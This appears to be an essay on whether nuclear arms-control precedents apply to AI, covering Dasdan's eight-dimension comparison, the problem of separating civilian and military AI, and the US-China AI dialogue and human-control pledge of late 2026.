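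### Is AI enough like the bomb?

Matthijs Maas drew his lessons more from how people and organisations handled nuclear weapons than from the physics. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he argues that shared norms, once built into institutions, can slow or counter the spread of a weapon. He also finds that organised groups of experts can get arms control started before governments are interested. Finally, he warns that complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents". Many military AI systems will be like this, so a promise of "meaningful human control" will not prevent accidents by itself.

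None of these lessons requires AI to have anything like uranium. This makes them harder to refute by listing technical differences between AI and nuclear weapons, but also less useful for deciding what a treaty should limit.

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Both technologies have civilian uses, could cause catastrophe and have led to arms races. Only AI is general-purpose, decentralised, often free to download and led by private companies. Klyman and Piliero consider the differences more important and recommend rules for behaviour instead of attempts to contain the technology. For example, they would adapt the 1972 naval agreement on incidents at sea so that states announce dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

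Some of the ten differences could disappear. Klyman and Piliero list AI as lightly regulated, but governments chose this, and regulation of nuclear energy also came after the technology existed. They also note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave governments a reason to act, and a disaster involving AI could do the same.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, an essay for Perry World House, Dumbacher (2025) compares advanced AI with information technology. She contrasts "kinetic" technologies such as aircraft, chemical weapons and nuclear fission, which do physical damage directly, with "non-kinetic" ones such as the internet, radio and automation. Several binding treaties cover kinetic technologies. For non-kinetic ones, she finds technical coordination of radio frequencies, non-binding recommendations on cyber operations, and nothing on automation. She argues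 that leaders felt less urgency about non-kinetic technologies because the harm was intangible and the uses were mixed, especially if controls meant giving up a national advantage.

Radio does not fit her argument well, because the international radio regulations are a binding treaty. States accepted them because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, which harms everyone. This suggests that states can agree to binding rules for intangible technologies when the harm is shared. The risk of losing control of AI could have the same effect if governments come to believe it is real, but their fear of falling behind makes agreement harder.

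### Eight dimensions, and a claim about separation

Dasdan (2025) is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance. He rates AI as less suited to arms control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on all eight dimensions he considers. The last column of the table below compares his ratings for AI with evidence from drones, data centres and diplomacy.

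| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | AI | How well the AI rating holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic | Plausible for AI in general; varies between uses |
| Dual use | Separable by enrichment | Inseparable | Mostly true of training, less true of use |
| Verification | Observable materials | Unobservable software | Wrong for large data centres, right for finished models |
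| Reputational costs | High | Low; AI brings prestige | Wrong for autonomous weapons, which most states want to restrict |
| Entry barriers | Very high | Low | Wrong for new frontier models, right for copies |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Fibre-guided drones can replace autonomous ones in some attacks |
| Time available | Decades | Years | Fair |
| Economic and military convergence | Military only | Both | Largely repeats the first two rows |

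The score of eight out of eight is less impressive than it looks. Three of the dimensions measure much the same thing, AI's value to both armies and businesses. Dasdan also rates biological weapons as observable, although he cites research finding that verification failures made the Biological Weapons Convention largely ineffective.

He says civilian and military AI cannot be separated, and calls this "the decisive structural barrier". Because the same models, training methods and hardware serve both purposes, he argues, a country could stop military AI only by stopping economic AI, which would ruin the country. He is largely right about training. The Pentagon and ordinary businesses buy models from the same companies, and an inspector watching a training run could not tell which customers the finished model would serve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026),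 a paper from OpenAI, adds that general models are taking over tasks that used to need specialised ones, which makes separation harder.

But Dasdan himself says civilian and military AI differ in their "deployment contexts", and states can limit those. For example, a rule against letting software launch nuclear weapons doesn't restrict chatbots. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons but continued to sell the same models to companies. Such limits may be hard to verify, but states can still define what they prohibit.

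Civilian and military nuclear technology are also harder to separate than he suggests, as India's 1974 test showed, yet states agreed to inspections. A limit on large training runs would apply to both civilian and military AI, so it wouldn't need to separate them. Businesses would resist a limit, but having to declare the runs would burden them much less.

Dasdan's main test is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Most of those drones had human pilots, so the war is weak evidence about whether civilian AI can be separated from military AI. It shows that armies fighting for survival will not give up a useful weapon, and the same was true of submarines.

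### Owners, profits and a decisive lead

The Belfer report's five features leave out who owns a technology. Governments paid for nuclear weapons and owned them, so they could give them up by treaty. For AI, they would first have to pass laws that bind companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest following the Outer Space Treaty, which makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give each government a reason to supervise its own developers, though other countries would still need to find out what those developers had done.

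The five features include low cost but not high profit. A country that dismantled a missile saved money, whereas one that cancelled a training run might lose a product and the taxes on it. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump said he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Profits may sometimes help, since companies that depend on foreign customers have reason to accept inspections that reassure those customers, but so far this is mainly a possibility.

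Dasdan counts 26 years from the start of the nuclear programme in 1942 to the NPT in 1968. Modern AI dates from about 2012, so the same interval would end in about 2038. Because AI changes quickly, negotiators would have to write rules for models that do not exist yet or keep revising the rules they have.

The most serious omission may be the possibility that one state gains a decisive lead, because this affects whether states want an agreement at all. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and submarines that governments had counted on to survive a first strike might be easy to find. They present this as an illustration, and list as an open question how quickly such advantages would spread to other countries.

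A government that expects to win such a race could rationally prefer it to a deal. Dasdan gives three reasons why it should still want a deal: losing control of AI would harm the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and a lead may not last. He concedes that the first reason works only if leaders take the danger seriously. Nuclear history supports the third, since the American monopoly lasted four years and did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Open-weight models now trail the best private ones by months. But a lead of a few months could matter more if AI were doing most of the research.

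Trump appears to believe that a lead in AI can be decisive. According to Frudd, he told reporters in November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue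 amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

The closest nuclear precedent for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The channel resembles none of the four plans. It is a confidence-building measure, like the incident notices that Klyman and Piliero had recommended, but it does not include the notices of large training runs that they also recommended.

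Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger for using the planned incident channel to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks both governments will first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even with reporting laws, companies would still need time to understand what had happened, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Chris McGuire, a former American official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

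Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would fit Maas's second lesson, because specialists who compare tests may later be able to design checks that both governments trust.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the decision to start an operation, which few armies want to leave to software.

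China's version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

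The US and Chinese governments have published no proposal for verified limits on training or possessing advanced AI. Trump says he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to Xinhua's Japanese service, China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance but is still willing to talk to Washington. US Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which would apply only to the United States unless other countries joined.

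American policy comes closest to the nuclear precedents in its export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between that race and the promise of human control. He may be right about a promise that covers launching military operations, since a country can keep it without slowing its research, but a limit on training would directly affect the race.

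Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Sky News Arabia reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump and Xi could put the Shenzhen promise in writing there and define a "major military action". Inspectors still couldn't check whether the promise was being kept, but the two governments would at least have agreed on what would break it.
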